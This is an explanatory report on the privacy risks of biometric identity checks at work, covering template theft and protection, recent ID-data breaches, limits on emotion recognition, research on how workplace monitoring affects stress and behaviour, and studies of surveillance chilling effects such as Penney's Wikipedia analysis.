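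A stolen template is less immediately useful than a password because a thief can't present a string of numbers to a camera, and a template from one vendor's network doesn't work with another's. But a thief with access to the network that produced it can compute templates from social media photos and compare them with the stolen one to find out whose it is. Researchers have also trained neural networks to reconstruct a face from a template, sometimes closely enough to match the original person. The thief would then have to get the reconstructed face past a liveness check.

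Raw video and audio are more useful to an impersonator because they work against any vendor's system and are what deepfake and voice-cloning tools take as input. Barrington and colleagues needed only two short recordings of each speaker to make clones that most listeners accepted. A check meant to stop impersonation collects a clear view of the face, a document proving whose it is, and sometimes a voice sample, and an impersonator could get all of these in a breach. A leaked verification clip adds little risk for an executive with hours of talks online, since impersonators can work from public footage, as the Arup fraudsters did, but it adds a great deal for someone who has kept her face and voice off the internet.

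Engineers can make templates replaceable even though faces are not. One way is to give each user a secret rotation $R$ and store the rotated template $Rx$ instead of $x$. At each check, the software applies the same rotation to the live template $y$. Rotation changes the numbers but preserves the angle between two templates, so the match score stays the same:

$$\frac{(Rx) \cdot (Ry)}{\lVert Rx \rVert \, \lVert Ry \rVert} = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

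In a toy example, a user's original template is $x = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the template from a live check is $y = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their similarity score, the dot product, is 0.96. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which also score 0.96, so the company can store the rotated template instead of the original. If a thief steals it, the company can switch the user to a half turn, which makes her template $(-0.8, -0.6)$. The stolen template scores 0 against the new one, so it is useless for logging in. Services that use different rotations also can't easily link their records of the same person.

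A thief who steals both the rotation and the template can undo the rotation, so the company has to store them separately, for instance by keeping the rotation on the user's phone. Some schemes discard information so that nobody can fully reverse them, but this makes matching somewhat less accurate. Others compare templates while they remain encrypted, which takes more computing. These methods reduce the harm from a stolen template, but they don't protect the passport scan and video that a company stores alongside it.

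### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

Thieves have mostly taken documents and images. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that an intruder had accessed its customer-support data through a contractor, 5CA. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million such photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Stahie's *Discord Data Breach* (2025) reports that 5CA denied that anyone had hacked its systems.

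The contractor had been using the ID photos to review age appeals, so some victims had presumably sent in a passport or licence to dispute an earlier decision about their age. A mistaken age check could therefore have led to the theft of their ID photos.

On 1 September 2026, the security journalist Brian Krebs revealed a much larger breach when he reported that a criminal site called Nexus was selling scans of North American identity documents. The seller had used Krebs's Virginia driver's licence as a free sample. Krebs (2026) recounts in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* that he traced the scans to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company whose customers include entertainment venues, car rental firms and cannabis shops. The sample included infrared and ultraviolet images of the licence, which capture hidden security features and could help a forger make a copy that document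 readers accept.

Hackers who breached IDScan advertised 153 million driver's licence scans. IDScan's preliminary estimate was that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people, according to Whittaker (2026) in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*. Repeated scans of the same licence could account for some of the gap, but IDScan says it has not seen the complete set of stolen data. The intruder had access from April until early September. IDScan posted a notice on its website but told search engines not to index the page, according to Smalley (2026) in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*.

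IDScan mostly checked documents at doors and counters, so this was not a breach of face templates from video calls, but its storage arrangements still matter for remote checks. By default, IDScan kept every scan from new customers in its cloud, and those on the cheapest plan could not change that. That September, an industry group examined 26 vendors of ID-reading products and found that ten published nothing about how long they kept the images. Lawmakers from both US parties have since questioned IDScan and four other companies, including Persona, about their data retention and sharing.

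Two other incidents in 2026 involved faces more directly. In August, TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* reported that ClarityCheck, a reverse image search and identity verification service, had left a 450-gigabyte database with more than 9 million user images exposed. A researcher found the database, and criminals may also have found it.

Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models, confirmed a security breach in the spring. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of its data and published samples, including two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). At least seven class actions followed, alleging that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots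 of workers' computers (Bindley, 2026, *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*). No court had ruled on the allegations at the time of that report. If they are true, the thieves have several minutes of a named person speaking to a camera, which is what a deepfake maker would most want.

### New uses for the same data

Companies can also use the data in ways the person did not expect, even without a breach. A log of who passed a check and when also serves as an attendance record. An employer with a continuous feed of a worker's face and voice needs only new software to measure her attention or mood.

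Verification vendors sell more than confirmation of a person's identity. In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of the vendor Persona's front-end files open on the internet. The files listed 269 possible checks, including face comparison against watchlists and searches for bad press in categories such as terrorism, according to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026). Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the same code already reaches every user's device and that customers choose only the checks they need. His answer is reasonable, and the files were code, not customer records, but someone sending a selfie to prove her age still has little way of knowing which checks the company requesting it has switched on.

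Discord tried Persona for age checks for less than a month. In an archived version of its help page, Discord told some British users that Persona might store their information for up to seven days. Song said that Persona had deleted the data immediately after each check, but users had no way to tell which account was right.

Companies may also use the data to train AI. Entrust lists improving its verification services as one purpose for biometric data, where the law allows. Persona and Microsoft say they do not train models on the biometric data they handle. In the best-known enforcement case, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2021 that Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had built from those pictures.

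Employers have begun collecting data on their own staff for the same purpose. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional screenshots, to train AI agents that can do office work, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). A Meta spokesperson said the data would not be used for surveillance or performance reviews, according to heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*. Unlike verification footage that is later reused, this data was collected for training from the start. But it shows that recordings of people at work now have value to AI developers, which gives a company holding verification footage a reason to reuse it.

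Data can also leave the employer. Some of the most common workplace monitoring programs have passed workers' names, email addresses and other personal details to hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it, according to an investigation by three American universities cited in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026). Entrust and Persona both say they may disclose biometric data in response to a warrant or subpoena, though a vendor can't hand over data it has already deleted.

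### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

The European Union restricts one of these uses. Article 5 of its AI Act bans the sale or use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 violators have been liable for fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

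The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or the way someone types. It does not cover software that judges mood from the wording of an email. It also does not cover software that detects tiredness, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. A liveness check can still require an employee to smile, since detecting a smile is different from inferring that she is happy.

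The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, extend the ban on emotion recognition at work to job applicants. They do not let employers use the safety exception to justify general monitoring of stress. In education, they permit software that tracks a student's eyes during an online exam, but not emotion recognition that infers how interested and attentive students are. The ban protects staff more than customers, so it stops a call centre from using voice analysis to track its agents' emotions, but not those of callers.

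California adopted a similar measure for workplaces when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools that recognise or predict a person's emotional state or collect data from the nervous system. It exempts some employers, including those in industries subject to federal law or contracts, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026).

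## What does being monitored do to people at work?

Bans on emotion recognition stop employers from inferring workers' moods from their faces, but leave most workplace monitoring legal. Psychologists have studied the effects of this monitoring since the 1980s, mostly in call centres and laboratories. They call it electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to observe, record and analyse what workers do.

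Nearly all of this research is about how fast or how well people work, whereas an identity check such as a selfie test verifies who an employee is and gives her no information about her performance. The research is still the best available guide to how people react when their employer monitors them with software. Two of the studies, a trial of fingerprint readers for recording attendance and an experiment that assigned staff to keep their cameras on or off, also come fairly close to biometric checking.

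### Two meta-analyses

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 70 samples from studies dated 1986 to 2022. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and gives the larger ones more weight. Each result is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when monitoring and the outcome are unrelated. Counterproductive behaviour, the last outcome in the table, includes working slowly on purpose, wasting company resources and mistreating colleagues.

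| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These are small effects. Suppose a firm monitors half its workers, and stress follows a bell curve in both halves. A correlation of $r = 0.11$ then means that the average stress of the two groups differs by

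$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}} \approx 0.22$$

standard deviations. The chance that a randomly chosen monitored worker is more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That comes to about 56%, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference.

Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects probably do serious harm to people who are monitored for hours a day over many years. That could be right, but people might also get used to monitoring, and few studies follow workers long enough to tell. The true effect on stress also varies a lot between studies, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.18. If the effects follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with lower stress in about a quarter of settings.

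The other main meta-analysis, by Ravid and colleagues, covers 94 samples and 23,461 people in its published version. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and it found more stress whatever form the monitoring took. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was open and less invasive. An earlier version by Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, covers 73 samples and 17,512 people. It found a correlation of 0.19 between monitoring and stress, corrected for measurement error. Using that correlation would raise the 56% above to about 61%. The correlation stayed between 0.15 and 0.22 whether employers watched the person or the work, and whether they watched continuously or now and then. The earlier version also found a slight gain in task performance, but the larger published version found no evidence of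 one.

The stress result is relevant to identity checks because it suggests that monitoring strains people even when its purpose is harmless. Monitoring for safety or record-keeping, the category closest to an identity check, had a correlation of 0.16 with stress. But that figure comes from only four samples and 538 people, and its confidence interval includes zero.

Siegel's figures leave some doubt about whether monitoring causes the stress. The correlation was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies. Siegel and colleagues think laboratories understate the effect, because putting pegs in a box for five minutes, with no pay or job at stake, is very different from real work. However, almost all the field studies compared existing workplaces or employees, without assigning anyone to be monitored. Call centres monitor heavily and are stressful for other reasons, so some of the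 field correlation could reflect the kind of job that is monitored.

### Explanation, control and feedback

Workers react better to some kinds of monitoring than others. In Ravid's earlier version, workers who knew more about how their employer monitored them had better attitudes (a correlation of 0.24) and were more satisfied (0.38). Workers with more say over how and when they were monitored also had better attitudes (0.24) and thought the monitoring fairer (0.26). Workers under more invasive monitoring, which tracks more things or leaves people less control, felt less autonomous (−0.22).

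It is less clear that openness reduces stress. Ravid and colleagues found only two studies that compared more and less open monitoring on that outcome, too few to pool. Kalischko and Riedl's (2021) review, *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, counts results instead of pooling them. It lists five studies in which fully announcing the monitoring beforehand weakened its effect on stress. Overall, monitoring worsened stress in 13 studies, made no difference in five and reduced it in two. Such a count is weak evidence because it gives a study of 40 students the same weight as one of 4,000 employees, but the meta-analyses found an effect in the same direction.

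Siegel and colleagues also found that monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it did not. Job satisfaction fell further when monitoring came with performance targets. If these differences are real, much of the harm comes from employers judging people's output, and a check that only confirms who someone is should do much less harm.

All 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from the field, so the comparison may only reflect the difference between laboratory and field studies.

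### Monitoring and rule-breaking

Employers often monitor staff to stop misconduct, but Siegel's table shows a small correlation between monitoring and more misconduct. To find out why, Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees. According to their article, which EQ Consultants reposted, monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. The survey can't show that monitoring caused this behavior, since a company with a theft problem has more reason to install monitoring.

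In *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off*, Mellor (2022) describes an experiment in which 200 employees completed a series of tasks and had a chance to cheat. The half who were told beforehand that they would be under electronic surveillance cheated more than the others.

Thiel's team attributes the result to a loss of agency. People who know they are being watched feel less responsible for their own conduct, as if policing it were the watcher's job. Employees who felt that their employer treated them fairly were less likely to react this way, according to Starling Insights. Supervisors' intentions seem to matter too. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring data to control their staff. It contrasts this with using the data to help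 staff develop.

Secrecy about how a check works may also affect dishonesty. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), 170 students at Paderborn University each drew a numbered card in private and reported the number on a computer. One winner per session could receive €15 times the reported number. Nearly every card was a 2, which let the researchers see who had lied. An auditor, either an experimenter or a computer program, might then check the winner's card. The chance of a check rose with the reported number, and the chance of a penalty rose with the size of the lie. A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 had a 60% chance of receiving €90 and a 40% chance of receiving €15, for an average of €60, twice the €30 for an honest report.

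About half the students knew these rules. Among them, 48% lied to the human auditor and 49% to the machine, mostly by a modest amount. The other students knew only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check them and whether to cut their payment. In this group, 47% of those facing the machine lied by the maximum amount, compared with 21% of those facing the human.

Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people who can't estimate their odds of being caught tend either to be honest or to lie as much as they can. People may also feel less ashamed in front of a machine. The experiment was small, and the comparison of how far people lied to the two secretive auditors includes only 39 liars. The share of students who lied at all did not differ significantly between the groups.

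Verification vendors have a good reason to hide how their liveness checks work, since attackers would use the information. In this experiment, hidden rules did not deter liars, and with a machine auditor the lies got bigger. But the result may not apply to professional impostors, because they have already decided to deceive, while the students were deciding whether to exaggerate a number.

### Software as the watcher

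In many identity checks, software that can't recognise a colleague replaces a person who might have. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments on how people react to that change.

The second experiment closely resembles a monitored video meeting. It put 157 students into Zoom breakout rooms to think up themes for an amusement park. Some groups met a research assistant who would be checking on them. In the others, an account named "AI Technology Feed" joined the call, though the researchers had made the account and there was no AI behind it. After three minutes, every group received the same criticism, that it was not producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone on a second task. Those who believed an AI was watching criticised the surveillance more and performed worse.

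In a third experiment, with 117 participants, the watcher stayed in the room throughout in both conditions and the criticism came in writing, to make sure the difference came from the kind of watcher. The results were similar, and participants who thought an AI was watching them also reported less autonomy. In the other two experiments, people recalled being monitored by a person or an AI, or imagined working in a monitored call centre. They again felt less autonomy under AI monitoring and said they would be more inclined to resist it.

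Schlund and Zitek attribute this to people's beliefs about algorithms. People expect a human observer to understand context and make allowances, but they expect software to misread anything unusual, so they restrict their own behaviour. One student who had taken exams under monitoring software said, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." People may overrate human observers, but her worry about being misread was reasonable, since deepfake detectors often flag people for sitting still. For the same reason, keeping still might not have helped her.

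The experiments compare two kinds of monitoring, so they do not show how much worse either is than no monitoring. They do suggest a remedy, because the extra loss of autonomy and the extra resistance shrank when participants in the call-centre scenario read that the algorithm was meant to help them develop. An employer could not truthfully say this of an identity check, which teaches the employee nothing. At most, the employer could tell her that the check protects her from being impersonated.

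The evidence is mixed. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), experienced Minecraft players made iron pickaxes in three ten-minute rounds while a manager, shown on screen as an avatar, watched and rated them. Their pay depended on the rating. The AI manager was a working system, unlike Schlund and Zitek's. It paid less than human managers did, but its players stayed just as motivated. Motivation depended on how fair players thought their treatment was, and they did not judge the AI to be less fair despite its lower wages. A second AI system rated players even more harshly, cutting wages by 60% on average.

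These two results are compatible, since people may resent software that constrains them and still accept its verdict as impartial. That would be a problem for identity checks. An employee whom the software wrongly rejects might blame her lighting or her phone and not complain, so the employer would never learn that its system fails some of its staff.

Surveys of workers agree more with Schlund and Zitek's findings. For *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025), van Zoonen and von Bonsdorff surveyed, in three waves, 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Algorithmic surveillance was associated with less trust, a weaker sense of fairness and more concern about privacy, especially when workers thought the data ignored the context of their work.

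### Four weeks with the camera on

An identity check on a video call requires a face in the frame, and a continuous check requires it for the whole call. The burden on employees therefore includes having to leave their cameras on.

*The fatiguing effects of camera use in virtual meetings*, by Shockley, Gabriel and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 103 employees of BroadPath, a health care services company in Tucson. Each participant kept the camera on in meetings for two weeks and off for two weeks, and half the group started with it on. The researchers compared the same person's fatigue under both conditions, so differences in temperament or workload between employees could not explain the result. People reported more fatigue with the camera on, while the number of hours they spent in meetings had no detectable effect on their fatigue.

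Being on camera tired women and newer employees most, PsyPost reported. This is probably because looking presentable and engaged is more of a strain for people whose colleagues judge their appearance more or who have yet to establish themselves. In the University of Arizona's *Turning Cameras Off During Virtual Meetings Can Reduce Fatigue, UArizona Research Finds*, Gabriel mentions the pressure to have a professional background and keep children out of the room.

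A survey supports the idea that thinking about their own faces tires people. Ratan, Miller and Bailenson (2022), in *Facial Appearance Dissatisfaction Explains Differences in Zoom Fatigue*, asked 613 adults about fatigue after video meetings. Fatigue was 14.9% higher among women than men and 11.1% higher among Asian than White participants. Participants' dissatisfaction with their own faces statistically accounted for these differences. Because this was a survey, the effect might also run the other way, with people who were already tired judging their faces more harshly.

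Jeremy Bailenson, who co-wrote the survey, has proposed that video calls tire people for reasons besides self-view: everyone seems to stare from close range, and participants work harder to send and read nonverbal cues. *Fatigued individuals show increased conformity in virtual meetings* describes these explanations and also links the tiredness to going along with the group.

The BroadPath experiment involved one company, where being on camera in front of colleagues tired employees even though no software was analysing their faces. Employees who know that a detector is also checking them for signs of fakery might find the camera more tiring, or they might forget about the software within a week. New employees, who found the camera especially tiring, probably also listen more than they talk, which makes a detector more likely to flag them wrongly.

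### Fingerprint attendance in Karnataka

The closest thing to a randomised trial of biometric checks on staff took place in the Indian state of Karnataka, where many nurses, doctors and other employees of rural health centres regularly failed to turn up. *The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017) covers 322 of these centres. The state gave a randomly chosen group of them fingerprint readers, which staff had to press with a thumb on arriving and leaving, and which sent the records to officials. This was human verification in the strict sense, because a fingerprint reader, unlike a paper register, makes it hard for a colleague to sign in for someone who is at home.

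Attendance among medical staff rose by about 15%. The gain came from nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists, while doctors did not come in noticeably more often. Patients seem to have benefited, since fewer babies in the areas with readers had a low birth weight.

Staff at the centres with readers also became less satisfied with their jobs, and the centres found it harder to recruit and keep nurses, technicians and pharmacists. State and local officials, who had launched the reform, were reluctant to use the new data to discipline anyone because they feared conflict with staff. Some pregnant women went to larger public hospitals or private ones to give birth, but the trial could not fully separate their reasons.

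The Karnataka study is good evidence that biometric checks can change behaviour at work, and that employees may dislike them enough to leave or stay away. It is weaker evidence on whether they object to giving a fingerprint, because the fingerprint reader also made it harder to skip work on full pay, and staff could well have resented an equally reliable punch card just as much. An employer who also uses the log of remote identity checks as an attendance record should therefore expect the resistance that comes with attendance control.

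### Where monitoring has helped

The meta-analyses find no benefit to performance on average, but several field studies do find one, and they have some features in common.

In two studies of call centres, Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye*, found that employees handled calls better when less time passed between assessments. Those whose supervisors used the monitoring system more often also did better work and were more willing to help beyond their formal duties. They were no more or less likely to shirk, which is weak evidence against Thiel's account. The studies are observational, and supervisors who monitor often may be more attentive managers in other ways.

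Bhave also reviewed earlier experiments, in which monitoring tended to improve performance on simple tasks and harm it on complex ones. Kalischko and Riedl list seven studies in which monitoring had a weaker effect on performance when tasks were difficult. The usual explanation is that being watched increases arousal, which helps with routine work but distracts from hard thinking. Specific goals can also help. Siegel and colleagues cite a field experiment in which monitored airline captains cut their fuel use, especially when they had a limit to meet.

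Monitoring can also reduce theft. According to Case IQ, Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 restaurants that installed software to look for signs of employee theft in sales transactions. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7%, which the researchers had not expected. Waiters who could no longer steal apparently put more effort into selling. The software flagged specific suspicious acts for the owners without filming anyone's face.

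Random checks have a mixed record. An experiment with 768 employees of an American telemarketing company, who phoned people to ask for donations, varied how often the company appeared to audit the pledges they reported. Some employees cheated more when they thought audits were rare, so the checks deterred them. Many others did not change their behaviour, and monitoring may demoralise them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. Employers that set up identity checks face a more extreme version of this problem, since nearly everyone they check is honest about who they are.

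In 2009, the US Transportation Security Administration received more than 7,000 complaints about property that had vanished during airport screening. Most staff were honest, but the agency installed cameras to deal with the few who were stealing. Boston University's *I spy with my camera eye* reports that Michel Anteby, an organisational scholar who has studied the screeners, argues that this kind of surveillance can backfire. His fieldwork found that screeners felt managers noticed their mistakes but otherwise overlooked them, so they tried to stay out of view, and managers took that as a reason to watch more closely. Although the cameras were there for security, they damaged relations with the staff. They could also protect honest screeners, because footage that exposes a thief can also clear someone whom a passenger wrongly accuses.

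Pooled data give some support to monitoring for security. In Ravid's earlier version, monitoring for safety or administrative reasons correlated at 0.20 with task performance across ten samples, while monitoring with no stated reason showed no gain. Most successful monitoring had a specific target, such as theft or call quality, and a reason that staff could understand. An identity check before a large payment has both, but a detector that runs through every weekly meeting has a much vaguer target.

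### How much of this applies to identity checks

Whether identity checks are worth having depends on how many impostors they stop and how much they burden everyone else. The monitoring studies are evidence only about the burden. Their most quoted finding, that monitoring does not improve performance, is not an argument against identity checks, because nobody installs a liveness check to make people work faster.

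Loss of autonomy is the harm most likely to carry over to identity checks, because it does not depend on anyone measuring output. A worker who has to stop, face the camera and turn her head on command has lost some control over her time, and she may lose more if the request comes without warning, as Uber's selfie checks do. Ravid's figures on control suggest that workers would resent a check less if it came at a predictable time or if they could postpone it for a few minutes. But predictable checks are also easier for a cheater to prepare for, so an employer trying to catch a handover between two people has a reason to make checks unpredictable.

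Identity checks probably also make employees feel distrusted, though how much may depend on who has to take them. Siegel and colleagues argue that employees read monitoring as a sign that their employer doesn't trust them and may respond by putting in less effort. A check that everyone takes on joining a meeting, including the chief executive, doesn't single anyone out. Zoom's Deep Face lets one participant request a check of another during a call, which is closer to an accusation. The people who get these requests might not be a random selection, because listeners who are watching for fakes easily mistake genuine voices for clones.

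The fatigue from being on camera almost certainly carries over, but only to checks that need the camera on for a long time. A selfie on joining takes seconds, but a firm that requires video throughout a call so that a detector can run puts employees in the same condition that the BroadPath participants found tiring.

The effects of targets, rankings and constant feedback should mostly not carry over to identity checks, provided that the company keeps check data out of performance management. Most people who pass an identity check receive no judgement on their work. People the system wrongly rejects are in effect being judged, and the consequences are serious if their income depends on passing. Studies of monitoring rarely include anything comparable, so their averages could understate the stress on people like Pa Edrissa Manjang, whom the software repeatedly failed to recognise, and overstate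 it for colleagues it recognises every time.

Thiel's finding about responsibility might also apply to verification badges. If people behave less carefully when they think a system is policing them, an employee who sees a "Verified Human" badge beside a colleague's name might feel less need to question that colleague's request to send HK$200 million to five bank accounts. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test with a staged payment request.

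None of these studies randomly assigned remote workers to liveness or face-matching checks and then measured their stress, trust or willingness to stay. Ravid and colleagues' earlier version separates monitoring of the person, such as video or location tracking, from monitoring of the work. The correlation with stress was 0.22 for the first and 0.17 for the second, too close to tell apart. They note that few studies cover monitoring of people's thoughts, feelings or physiology, and that researchers seldom record whether monitoring happened in an office or at home. Workers may feel differently about a camera in their bedroom than about one at a reception desk.

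The research also concentrates on employees, who have a continuing relationship with whoever watches them. Job applicants, bank customers and guests from other companies have no such relationship, and they might mind a single check less because it ends quickly, or more because they have no reason to trust the organisation running it. Half the studies in Siegel's analysis also date from 2009 or earlier, before most people had unlocked a phone with their face. Familiarity with face recognition could have made such checks seem more normal, although people choose to unlock their own phones this way and the phone does not send the result to an employer.

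A company could answer several of these questions cheaply while introducing a check. It could first turn on Deep Face or a Teams detector in randomly chosen departments, much as Jharkhand randomized its rollout by sub-district, and compare stress, camera use, complaints and resignations there with those in the departments still waiting.

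## Do identity checks make people speak and act differently?

People feel stress and fatigue during a check. A check could also change behaviour unnoticed, if someone drops an awkward question, skips a meeting or doesn't ring a helpline because she knows others can identify her. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people hold back from lawful speech or action because somebody is, or may be, watching or identifying them. The effect is hard to measure because researchers have to count things that people did not say or do.

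### Why people might hold back

The conventional account treats holding back as a calculation. Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, worked it out for free-speech law in 1978. A person realises that somebody could connect her words to her name. She expects that this could cost her something, such as a lawsuit or her job. If the expected cost is greater than what she hopes to gain, she keeps quiet, although what she wanted to say was lawful. She speaks only if

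$$b > p \times c$$

where $b$ is the value to her of speaking, $c$ is the harm she would suffer if someone punished her for it, and $p$ is the chance that someone would.

Suppose an employee values getting a safety complaint heard at 10 points and would count losing her job as a loss of 1,000. If she thinks complaining carries a 0.5% chance of losing her job, her expected loss is 5 points and she complains. If a verified login makes her think the chance is 2%, her expected loss is 20 points and she doesn't complain, even if her employer doesn't intend to punish anyone.

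Jonathon Penney, a Canadian legal scholar, considers this account too narrow. In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) argues that most people know too little about the law to make such calculations. When they are unsure how to behave, they copy what others do, and being watched makes them copy more closely. In his view, a chilling effect produces speech as well as silence, because people say what they think others expect. *Book review* (Chen, 2026), a review of Penney's 2025 book on the subject, gives the example of passengers queuing at a bus stop. No law requires the queue, but anyone who would rather stand elsewhere either joins it or boards last.

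The two accounts predict different things. If people weigh the risk of punishment, the effect should grow with its likelihood and severity, and vanish when they are sure that nothing will happen to them. If they conform, they should drift towards the majority view even when they face no penalty, and the least certain should drift furthest. Some may not notice that they are doing it. Kaminski and Witnov (2015) use social psychology in *The Conforming Effect* to argue that surveillance influences people in this way without their noticing. Most field studies measure a fall in the number of people doing something, which fits both accounts.

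An experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, published in 2016, comes closer to separating conformity from fear of the law. Some participants saw terms of agreement reminding them that their online activity could be monitored, and those who believed their political opinions were outside the mainstream became less willing to express them on Facebook. That looks more like conformity, since the opinions were legal. In an interview quoted by Social Science Space (2016), Stoycheff explained that even people who said they had nothing to hide held back.

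Other evidence for conformity is weaker. Penney relies partly on experiments in which pictures of watching eyes made people behave better, but Northover and colleagues pooled such experiments in 2017 and found that the pictures did not make people more generous.

### Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), showing that the agency was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. The surveillance was already under way, so the change that month was in how much the public knew about it.

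Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people avoided reading about terrorism after the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance. He studied 48 English Wikipedia articles, on topics such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, that matched keywords the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Their average monthly views were 19.5% lower after the disclosures than before.

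A simple average could reflect a decline that had already begun, so Penney also fitted a model that separates a sudden drop from a change in trend:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - T) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of views in month $t$, $T$ is the month of the disclosures, and $D_t$ is 0 before them and 1 afterwards. The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures the existing trend, $\beta_2$ the immediate drop, and $\beta_3$ any later change in the trend. The term $\varepsilon_t$ is the month's random variation. Penney ran the model on several groups of articles because surveillance should affect views of articles about terrorism but not bridges.

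| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism-related (47, without the article on Hamas) | Just under 25% | Yes |
| The 30 that raised most privacy concern | About 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security (23) | A little over 19% | No |
| Infrastructure (34) | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

Traffic to the whole site fell by 15% that month, so the disclosures can explain only about ten percentage points of the drop in terrorism reading. The domestic security articles complicate the comparison because they should not have worried anyone, yet their traffic fell nearly as much as that of the terrorism articles, though the drop was not statistically significant. When Penney corrected for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the last, the gap widened, with drops of 25% for terrorism and 7% for domestic security.

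The evidence for a lasting effect depends on excluding the article on Hamas. With all 48 articles included, the trend after June 2013 did not differ significantly from the trend before. Without the Hamas article, monthly views grew by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and shrank by about 26,000 a month afterward. Penney had a good reason to remove it, because wars in Gaza raised its traffic from a usual 72,000 views a month to more than 1.2 million in July 2014.

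The Boston Marathon bombing on 15 April 2013 could also have contributed to the June drop, because such attacks lead people to look up terrorism. If it raised traffic in April and May, part of the drop was interest returning to normal.

Penney also asked 415 people online to rate how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the average answer was 2.62, slightly below the midpoint. This fits a modest effect, in which most people keep reading and some avoid the topics.

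### Google searches and the case for doubt

Alex Marthews, a privacy campaigner, and Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, collected data on Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries for *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014). Independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. A later version covered 41 countries and found that searches for the terms most likely to get someone into trouble with the government fell by roughly 4%, according to Penney's 2022 article.

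StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called one headline's claim, that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, a wild exaggeration of a small but definite change. The first version of the study had found that change only in the United States. According to Priceonomics, Americans kept searching for personally embarrassing subjects such as escorts, while users abroad searched for them less. The American pattern fits the calculating account, since people avoided searches that might interest a security agency but not those that would merely embarrass them.

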